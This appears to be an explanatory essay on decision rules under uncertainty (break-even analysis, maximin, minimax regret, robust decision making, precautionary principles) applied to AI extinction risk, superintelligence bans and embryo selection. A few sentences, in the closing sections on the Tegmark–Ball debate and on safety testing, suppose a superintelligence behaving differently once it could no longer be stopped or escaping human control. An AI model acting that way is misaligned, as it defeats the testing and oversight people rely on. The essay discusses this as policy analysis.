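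These results, from the March 2025 version, do not fit the $10 million value of a life they start from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending against ten years of income, but enters a life as worth 180 of those ten-year units when it is worth 180 single years of consumption. With consistent units, the main case would justify no spending, and the simulation averages are too high for the same reason.

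Safety spending can still be worthwhile. Under the same assumptions about effectiveness, the first dollars pay for themselves once the risk is above about 2.5%, and the median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the risk at 5%. But the case for spending depends on the size of the risk and how much the spending would reduce it, not only on the high value of life.

Lashkari doubts that anyone knows what the money would buy. With Covid-19, the deaths and the cost of preventing them were fairly clear, but many proposals for reducing AI risk would also slow AI down, so the lost benefits must be counted against them. He also asks whether a catastrophe must involve deaths, since mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power might qualify. A scale based on the value of a life would not count either one.

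AI companies have little reason to do this calculation on everyone's behalf. Jones told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down alone may expect its rivals to create the same danger anyway. He suggests that a tax on AI chips could fund safety research.

### Break-even analysis

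These models are more reliable when analysts use them to answer narrower questions. Break-even analysis finds the value of an unknown at which a decision would change, rather than the right amount of risk or spending. People must then judge whether the true value is above or below that threshold.

Jones's question is much easier to answer in this form. Spending 1% of GDP on safety for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per life, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points. To justify it, someone who thinks the risk is 1% has to believe that the money would remove about a twelfth of that risk, or about a sixtieth if they think the risk is 5%.

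The case for spending smaller sums is even clearer. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post, estimates that global spending on AI safety was just over $100 million in 2024. It uses Jones's results to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. That multiple has the same problem as Jones's figures, but the case for a smaller increase doesn't depend on them. Another $100 million would cost each American about 30 cents, and would break even if it lowered the risk by 3 in 100 million.

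The research institute RAND has applied the method to AI policy. An October 2025 report, listed on RAND's page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, examines what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. RAND followed it in March 2026 with a study of a major national investment in research on making AI trustworthy, safe and secure. According to the summary *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026) on the discussion site Society Speaks, the study tests whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

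Suppose the United States spends $100 billion on a programme to make AI more trustworthy. If the only benefit is a lower chance of extinction, and 340 million American lives are valued at $10 million each, the programme breaks even if it lowers that chance by 3 in 100,000. A sceptic who dismisses extinction might count only the chance of an AI accident costing $1 trillion. The programme would then have to lower that chance by 10 percentage points, a large reduction. If more trustworthy AI also brought $50 billion in benefits, perhaps because hospitals adopted it sooner, 5 points would be enough.

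Even people who worry about extinction should include ordinary accidents in such calculations. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND publication, uses four scenarios to explore how different costs from AI risks would change a country's net benefits. It argues that even small advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive lead over competitors. Unlike extinction, accidents leave records, so analysts can improve their estimates over time.

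A low break-even value can still be misleading. Nobody can check whether a programme lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in 100,000, so supporters of almost any project could claim that it does. Some safety research might also raise the risk, for instance by making a dangerous system seem ready for release. And passing the break-even test shows only that a project is better than doing nothing. The same $100 billion might save more lives if a government spent it on preparing for pandemics.

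The method gives no clear answer when believable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do for superintelligence. At γ = 2 and with no gain in lifespan, Jones's threshold is 4.9%. Both groups' medians for 2100 in the 2022 forecasting tournament were below that, while the average answers in the survey of AI researchers were well above it. If AI also halved the death rate, the threshold would be 29%, above all of those figures. A decision-maker would then have reason to prefer building superintelligence to never building it, but only if they trusted a forecast of longer lives that has no more evidence behind it than the forecasts of extinction.

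## Choosing a rule when probabilities are missing

When believable estimates fall on both sides of a break-even threshold, the decision-maker can try a rule that doesn't require probabilities. Decision theorists have proposed several, but these rules often lead to different choices.

The following example uses invented figures to show how much a choice can depend on the decision rule. A government can proceed with a technology now, proceed slowly or forgo it. The technology may be safe, dangerous in a way that developers can detect in time, or dangerous in a way that they cannot detect until the harm is done.

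| Option | Safe | Dangerous but detectable | Dangerous and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Proceed slowly | 60 | 40 | −60 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the technology is safe, going slowly gives up some of the benefit. If the danger is detectable, developers find and fix it, and society still gains 40. If the danger is hidden, going slowly only limits the damage.

### One table, three answers

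Under maximin, we choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −100 for proceeding now, −60 for proceeding slowly and 0 for forgoing, so the maximin choice is to forgo.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. To apply it, take the best payoff in each column (100, 40 and 0) and subtract each option's payoff from it:

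| Option | Safe | Detectable | Hidden | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 0 | 140 | 100 | 140 |
| Proceed slowly | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Forgo | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The smallest figure in the last column is 60, so this rule favours proceeding slowly. Forgoing does worse because it misses a gain of 100 if the technology is safe.

Expected value does need probabilities. Suppose they are 80% for safe, 10% for detectable danger and 10% for hidden danger:

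- now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 60
- slowly: 0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 46
- forgo: 0

Proceeding now comes out best. Three advisers could therefore agree on every payoff and still recommend three different options.

They would agree again if the hidden losses were ten times larger, at −1,000 and −600. The largest regrets would be 1,000, 600 and 100, and the expected values −30, −8 and 0, so all three rules would favour forgoing. The changes happen at different points along the way:

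| Hidden losses multiplied by | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forgo | Slowly | Now |
| 2 | Forgo | Forgo | Now |
| 5 | Forgo | Forgo | Slowly |
| 10 | Forgo | Forgo | Forgo |

The decision depends mostly on the size assigned to the worst case. Giving up on probabilities makes it depend even more on that figure, which has very little evidence behind it when losses are heavy-tailed.

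If forgoing the technology leaves humanity exposed to extinction from some other cause, every option has the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally.

### Where the rules come from, and their faults

The statistician Abraham Wald took maximin from the theory of zero-sum games, in which an opponent gains whatever the player loses. Preparing for the worst is sensible against someone who is trying to bring it about. But Wald extended the rule to decisions whose outcomes depend on nature, where no one is trying to make the worst happen.

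Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is tedious, badly paid and close to home. The other is excellent but requires a flight to Chicago, and the plane might crash. Maximin requires taking the tedious job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job is. Someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. In the government's table, raising the payoff for proceeding slowly with a safe technology from 60 to a million would not change which option maximin selects.

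Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only when maximizing expected value would lead to much the same ones. His example of taking a flight shows that people should use probabilities when they have them, as they do for flights, from accident statistics. Nobody has such statistics for superintelligence, and it is less clear how people should decide without probabilities.

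Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, accounts for missed benefits, but its result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose an official adds a fourth option: forgo the technology and spend heavily on defences in case a rival develops it. This option is worth 50 if the danger is hidden and −50 otherwise. The best payoff when the danger is hidden is now 50, so the largest regret for proceeding slowly rises from 60 to 110, while the largest regret for forgoing without the defences stays at 100. The rule now selects forgoing without the defences, although the option that caused the change is a poor one, with a largest regret of 150. Whoever lists the options can therefore influence the result without changing any payoffs.

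A third approach is to treat every state as equally likely. Proceeding slowly then has the highest average payoff, about 13. But if an analyst splits hidden danger into "hidden accident" and "hidden sabotage", with the same payoffs for each, there are four equally likely states. The average for proceeding slowly then falls to −5 and forgoing becomes the best option, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about the technology.

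In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) listed properties that a reasonable rule might have and worked out which of these rules have them. No rule has them all, so choosing one means deciding which fault matters least in a given case. Maximin's fault is serious for enhancement because the potential benefits are so large. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 review of models that combine climate and economics, also says that maximin's choices are often too conservative.

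### When some probabilities are known

The rules so far assume either one exact set of probabilities or none at all. Most real decisions fall in between. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg studied such cases, which he called ambiguous.

One of his examples uses two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and the second has an unknown mix. A player wins $100 for drawing a chosen colour. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or black. No probabilities fit both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the second, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

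Ellsberg put such bets to economists and statisticians at seminars, with no money at stake. Some kept to their choices after he explained the inconsistency, including Savage, whose theory of rational choice ruled those choices out. Later laboratory experiments found the same pattern.

The statistician Howard Raiffa thought such people were making a mistake. If they toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, they have exactly a 50% chance of winning from either urn, so they have no reason to avoid the second urn. This is a good reply about urns, but it is of little help with a new technology, because no coin toss can turn an unknown chance of hidden danger into a known one.

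*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a rule for choosing without a single known set of probabilities. The decision-maker lists the sets of probabilities they consider possible, calculates each option's expected value under each set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This is the same as maximizing expected value if they consider only one set possible, and it becomes maximin if they consider every set possible.

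In the government's case, suppose the chance of detectable danger is 10%, and the chance of hidden danger is somewhere between 5% and an upper limit. The lowest expected values depend on that limit:

| Highest chance of hidden danger considered | Now | Slowly | Forgo | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 34 | 0 | Now |
| 30% | 20 | 22 | 0 | Slowly |
| 50% | −20 | −2 | 0 | Forgo |

The rule is therefore reliable only if the range is well chosen. For AI, an analyst who includes every published forecast has to include Yampolskiy's 99%, and that one estimate could determine the choice. Leaving it out requires judging who is credible, and the rule was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

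Ellsberg suggested a less extreme rule that fits his observation that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. The rule averages an option's expected value on the best estimate with its lowest expected value, giving the best estimate more weight when confidence in it is higher. Suppose the best estimate of hidden danger is 10%, the upper limit is 50%, and the two get equal weight. Proceeding now scores (60 − 20) ÷ 2 = 20, proceeding slowly scores (46 − 2) ÷ 2 = 22, and forgoing scores 0. Under this rule, a wide range of estimates no longer forces the government to forgo the technology, but someone has to choose the weight.

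### Testing policies against many futures

All of these rules choose from a fixed list. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, is a procedure for improving the list. A policy is robust if it does reasonably well across many futures, even if it is the best in none of them. The steps are:

1. Propose a policy.
2. Use a computer model to run it through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
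3. Find the futures in which it fails and work out what they have in common.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those failures, and test it again.

In the government's table, proceeding slowly fails when the danger is hidden. Suppose the government adds outside inspections, which lower every payoff by 5 units but would uncover half of all hidden dangers in time. The payoffs become 55 if the technology is safe and 35 if the danger is detectable. If the danger is hidden, the average payoff is half of 40 plus half of −60, minus 5, or −15.

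At the original probabilities, the expected value is 46 with or without inspections. But if hidden losses are ten times larger, proceeding slowly with inspections has an expected value of +19, compared with −8 without them, so expected value would favour going ahead slowly over forgoing the technology. Finding a better option can matter more than changing the rule, though maximin would still reject this option because the inspectors may miss the danger.

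*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) used the approach on a much larger scale. It assembled 100 climate-economy models from published components, found the best emissions policy for each model, and then tested each policy in all 100 models, which gave 10,000 combinations.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. Peak warming under that policy is between 1.8°C and 2.6°C, depending on the model, compared with as much as 5°C across all the policies. If every model is treated as equally likely, the policy with the highest expected welfare ends net emissions nearly thirty years later.

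They traced the difference to an asymmetry in regret. Emitting 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, about four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little. The worst regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth permanently. This finding is useful even to someone who rejects minimax regret, because it identifies the scientific question on which the policy depends most.

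However, the two calculations behind the thirty-year gap differ in more than their attitude to regret. Rennels and colleagues also picked the policy with the smallest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. If the policies, weights and units are the same, minimising average regret must select the same policy as maximising average welfare, because the best possible result in each future is a fixed number. One difference is that the policy with the highest expected welfare was not among the 100 candidates. The study is also a modelling exercise that no government has adopted as a plan, and it did not go on to revise the winning policy.

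Several works from 2026 recommend this way of thinking for AI. Mengesha (2026) recommends robust decision making by name in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and argues that policies based on forecasts lead either to gridlock, when people cannot agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for responding to particular scenarios. An official could then see, before a crisis, that two plans conflict or that nobody has planned for a scenario.

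In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly favour strategies that do reasonably well across many futures. Their examples include technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, which would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) wants rules for public bodies that would work whether AI progress slowed, continued at its present rate or accelerated.

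These preparations are sensible, but most of them are compatible with proceeding now, proceeding slowly or forgoing superintelligence, so they do not settle the largest choice. The full procedure would also be harder to apply to that choice than to climate policy, because Rennels's team could draw on decades of published models, whereas people who study AI disagree about what a model should contain. The procedure also cannot test a policy against a danger that nobody has thought to include.

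### Clueless about distant effects

Every rule so far assumes that someone can specify the payoffs. The philosopher James Lenman challenged that assumption in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Even ordinary acts can change who meets whom and when children are conceived, and therefore who exists for the rest of history. The foreseeable effects of an act are a tiny part of all its effects. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, Lenman argued, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

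A common reply is that the unknown effects cancel out. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant, but so might killing her, and the bandit has no reason to think either more likely. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this reply for simple cases, such as helping someone across a road. She thinks it fails in complex cases, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

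Intelligence enhancement is a complex case because there are serious arguments both that smarter people might solve the alignment problem sooner and that they might build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose a programme has a visible benefit of 10 units and a distant effect of either +1,000 or −1,000. If the two effects are equally likely, the programme's expected value is 10. If we know only that the chance of the good effect is between 45% and 55%, the expected value could be anywhere from −90 to +110. Doubling the visible benefit would only shift that range to −80 to +120, so we still couldn't tell whether the programme does more good than harm.

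One response is to settle on a best guess, since people have to act, but a small and barely justified change in the guess could reverse the conclusion. Another is to ignore the distant effects and judge by the foreseeable ones. That is reasonable for helping someone across a road, but not for a technology that people want, or fear, largely because of its effects on the long-term future. A third is to look for actions that would help in either case, such as research into which effect is more likely. Cluelessness is not a reason to forgo the technology, because the distant effects of forgoing it are just as unclear.

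### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value has a further problem when the stakes have no limit. Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. In it, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. Suppose the wallet is worth 10 units, and Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises 10¹⁸ units, the expected reward is 1,000 units, so by expected value Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can raise the offer.

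Philosophers have offered several ways out:

- Put a ceiling on value. If no outcome can be worth more than a million units, the mugger's offer has an expected value of one billionth of a unit. But near the ceiling, saving another billion lives would count for almost nothing.
- Ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century. But a machine with a million independent faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, has a 63% chance of disaster overall. Someone who ignored each fault separately would think it safe.
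- Give larger promises lower probabilities. If a promise a thousand times larger is at least a thousand times less likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. This is plausible for muggers, but nobody has shown that the probabilities of real catastrophes fall that fast.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown why no solution is fully satisfying. Someone with a guaranteed prize could repeatedly accept a 1% cut in the chance of winning in return for a prize ten times larger. Each trade looks good, but after 1,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 23,000, and accepting every such trade can lead to chances as small as the mugger's. Someone who prefers the original prize has to reject at least one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

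Concern about AI does not have to depend on reasoning like the mugger's. The 5% median risk in Grace and colleagues' survey is higher than many risks that people insure against. The comparison fits better when someone defends a project by multiplying a tiny reduction in risk by trillions of future lives. An analyst can check for this by repeating the calculation with only the people now alive. If the project still breaks even, the case for it does not depend on those future lives. Otherwise, its supporters need much better evidence that it would reduce the risk at all.

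## What precaution requires

Governments that suspect a danger but can't yet measure it are more likely to cite the precautionary principle than maximin or minimax regret. The principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before anyone has proved harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. These versions range from a reminder not to wait for certainty to a ban on anything not proved safe.

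### From Rio to a ban

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require governments to take any particular step.

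About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists produced a stronger version at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network publishes, covers any threat to health or the environment, not only serious or irreversible ones. It calls for precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically" and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The clause on burden of proof has the largest practical effect because it determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

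The strongest versions of the precautionary principle prohibit an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Brent Blackwelder, president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, argued for one in 2002 when he testified about human cloning and genetic modification to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that if an activity carries an uncertain risk of significant damage, decisions should prevent it "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

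Suppose some researchers suspect that selecting embryos for intelligence raises the children's risk of a mental illness, but nobody has followed enough children to know. Under the Rio wording, a regulator could not cite the missing data as a reason to do nothing, and might pay for a register of the children's health. Under Wingspread, the companies selling embryo selection would have to produce evidence that the suspicion is wrong. Under Blackwelder's version, they would have to produce that evidence before they could sell the service.

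Sunstein accepts the weak version, which he considers close to a truism. It is still useful because some people demand certainty. In one survey he cites, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of the harm waiting can do, since proof of its link with lung disease came too late to prevent severe damage.

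### Can anyone follow a strong version?

Sunstein objects to a strong version of the precautionary principle, under which governments must regulate any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it leads "in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction carry risks as well. Anyone who applied it consistently would have to forbid both a technology and a ban on it. He thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and new technology is not.

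This objection applies to superintelligence, because a strong version of the precautionary principle rules out both building it and forgoing it. Building it might kill everyone. Forgoing it would let the 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom counts continue, and enforcing a worldwide ban would require powers that governments could abuse.

The objection is weaker for embryo selection. A couple who decline the scores give up an expected gain of about 3 IQ points, but they put nobody in danger. A rule against risks of harm can therefore forbid selection without also forbidding couples to decline it, unless the rule counts a missed benefit as a harm. The objection is somewhat stronger for heritable editing, because if editing could safely prevent a disease, forgoing it would leave some children ill.

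Defenders of the precautionary principle have tried to repair it by ignoring any risk that lacks a minimum level of evidence. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the evidence for a precaution's harms may also meet that minimum. Others argue that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that regulating is also an act, so a government is responsible for any harm its regulations cause.

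Steel's own answer starts from proportionality, the requirement that a precaution match the danger, and he makes it precise with two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also forbid it because of its side effects. Efficiency requires choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test.

The result depends on how much harm triggers the principle. If a plausible threat of a million deaths is enough, a halt to AI fails the consistency test, because it might leave more than a million people to die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. If the principle requires a plausible threat of extinction, the halt passes unless it could plausibly lead to extinction too, for example through a nuclear war over enforcement. A trigger that high ends the paralysis in many cases, but lesser harms then need a separate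 rule. Efficiency would favour a halt that left existing AI in use over one that closed every data centre. For embryo selection, it would favour accurate advertising and long-term health studies over a ban, if those steps would prevent most of the harm.

### Reserving the principle for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead limited the principle to cases in which maximin is reasonable. Sunstein (2024) quotes his example in *‘We simply do not know’*. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities should choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

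Gardiner built on conditions that the philosopher John Rawls had set for using maximin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

These conditions prevent paralysis, but Steel objects that they make the decision too easy. Several rules that usually conflict agree when the conditions hold, so Gardiner's cases don't show which rule to follow when a precaution is expensive. Sunstein makes a similar complaint and notes that one of Gardiner's examples, genetically modified crops, now looks badly out of date. This suggests that people can be too quick to conclude that the conditions hold.

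Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, and several colleagues proposed another limit in 2014. They would apply the principle only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, and leave local harms to ordinary risk management. Their main reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If humanity takes 50 independent gambles, each with a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin is about 40%, and ruin would wipe out the gains from earlier gambles. This is a good argument against judging each gamble separately. But the test can mislead people who misjudge how far a harm could spread, as Taleb and colleagues' application of it to genetically modified crops shows.

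*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) supports precautions against worst cases for three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes, politicians delay when the costs of precaution are immediate and the benefits distant, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

Sunstein's 2024 article makes the decision depend on two questions: how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein would probably allow the technology because the possible loss is small. He also warns that a society that spent heavily on preventing every conceivable catastrophe might have nothing left to address less severe but much more likely harms. Still,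 he considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### The conditions applied

Embryo selection and superintelligence meet almost opposite conditions:

| Condition | Embryo selection for intelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable probabilities (Gardiner) | Partly met: sibling data give the likely gain, but not every side effect | Met |
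| Little interest in further gains (Gardiner) | Met for many couples | Disputed |
| Unacceptable outcome possible (Gardiner) | Not met at present scale | Met |
| Outcome realistic (Gardiner) | Met for modest harms only | Met, on most experts' forecasts |
| Harm spreads through the whole system (Taleb) | Not met at present scale | Met |
| Harm irreversible (Taleb) | Not met for society, though a child lives with the result | Met |
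| Worst case far worse than the alternative's (Sunstein) | Not met | Met, unless forgoing it also risks extinction |

None of the narrower versions of the precautionary principle supports a ban on embryo selection. The Rio wording still supports inexpensive steps, such as monitoring the children's health. The conclusions in the table would change if most parents used the same few companies, because an undetected side effect could then affect many children.

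In the case of superintelligence, most of the disagreement is about the condition that we care little for the gains. Someone who takes an impersonal view might accept a long delay. On a person-affecting view, delay could deprive billions of people now alive of the chance of much longer lives, so someone who holds that view doesn't meet the condition unless they doubt that superintelligence would extend lives. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, but forgoing superintelligence guarantees only that this technology won't kill everyone.

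### The case for putting the burden on restrictions

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed replacing the precautionary principle with the proactionary principle, which places a high value on the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. Under More's principle, they should judge risks by the available science rather than by popular fears, count the benefits lost to a restriction, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

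More's demand for proportion is close to Steel's, and under the European Commission's guidance on precaution, regulators should also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. The main difference is that when the evidence is inconclusive, More would let innovators proceed, whereas the Wingspread Statement would make them wait.

The best argument for More's position is that delay kills people whom nobody can identify. If a new drug will save 10,000 lives a year, a regulator who spends two extra years checking it allows 20,000 deaths. The victims' families will probably never know that the drug could have helped, but if the regulator approves a drug that kills 100 people, their families may know whom to blame. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

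The same argument gives a rough estimate of the harm from delaying superintelligence. If superintelligence would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, each year of delay would result in 62 million preventable deaths, or about 0.78% of the eight billion people alive. On a simple count of those lives, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.78 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the threshold would be 0.078 points. The estimated harm from delay therefore depends on the same uncertain benefits as the case for building superintelligence.

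The proactionary principle suits risks that innovators and willing customers take on themselves. It is less persuasive when the risk falls on people who have not agreed to it, as it would with superintelligence.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, scientists and public figures including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which they had signed, asks for a prohibition that stays in place until there is:

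1. broad agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and
2. strong public support for building it.

It had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. The first condition places a heavy burden of proof on developers. The second requires public consent, so even a superintelligence that everyone agreed was safe would remain illegal if the public did not want it.

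Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both readings fit the wording, because the prohibition could end within a few years or never, depending on how much agreement counts as "broad" and how much support as "strong".

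Hardin also reports an American poll that the institute released with the statement. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because people can want some regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence quickly. The 64% figure is better evidence that the second condition is not yet met.

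Yudkowsky and Soares go further, claiming that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, have drafted a treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI development, possibly for decades. The treaty would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly fewer than some 2025 models needed. It would also require monitoring of training above 10²² calculations and require any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips to be in a monitored facility.

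The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on computing power weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, and a developer could train it without monitoring.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of such abuse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence might have unrivalled power. Their main argument is that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments impose strict controls on far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power. That comparison justifies a great deal of effort but not,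 by itself, a halt. As Steel's tests require, a government would also have to weigh the risk against what a halt would sacrifice and consider how well it would work.

### The demand to wait for evidence

Others want stronger evidence of danger before governments impose broad rules. *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, hosted by Shapira, is a debate about the statement. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said he had not seen persuasive evidence of how AI would cause extinction. He expects that by about 2030 an AI could solve the outstanding problems in mathematics and speed up science without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. He worries that a law against superintelligence would ban such a system. But even great success in mathematics would reveal little about what a system would do if it could escape human control.

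Ball would rely more on liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that liability is a poor remedy for extreme risks, since even a pandemic could cause far more damage than any company could pay for. Waiting for proof works best when early harms are small enough for people to learn from them, but the first conclusive evidence that superintelligence is dangerous might be the catastrophe itself.

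Ball also argued that researchers can find out whether a superintelligence is safe only by building at least large parts of it under controlled conditions. If so, a complete ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Allowing only an approved group to do the research would avoid this problem, but Ball fears it would create a dangerous monopoly.

### What would count as proof

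Tegmark proposes an AI regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The regulator would list unacceptable harms rather than define superintelligence, and companies would have to convince independent experts that their systems were unlikely to cause those harms. He said companies must calculate that a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before they can start building it. Ball replied that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for positive evidence about a plane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubts that anyone can write equivalent standards for a technology with so many uses.

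Tests alone would provide limited reassurance. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A developer can run that many tests on software that answers questions. But the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a superintelligence might behave differently once it could no longer be stopped.

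Developers would therefore need other evidence too. Scher and colleagues suggest that a government might lift the halt after alignment researchers had been solving problems for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and there were strong controls against misuse. Ord and colleagues' work on flawed arguments suggests that the risk should also stay acceptably low even if the main safety argument is wrong.

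The evidence needed for embryo selection is easier to specify. Researchers can measure the size of the gain with sibling studies and check for side effects by following the children over the long term. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine already puts the burden of proof on proponents by advising clinics to wait for such evidence. That is reasonable advice from a medical society, but a legal ban would need a stronger justification.

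### Who should have to prove it

Developers can usually gather safety evidence more cheaply than the public, and they profit if the technology succeeds. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) argues that putting the burden of proof on firms makes it clear to them that they must research the risks. But developers also have a reason to find their own products safe, so independent experts should check their research.

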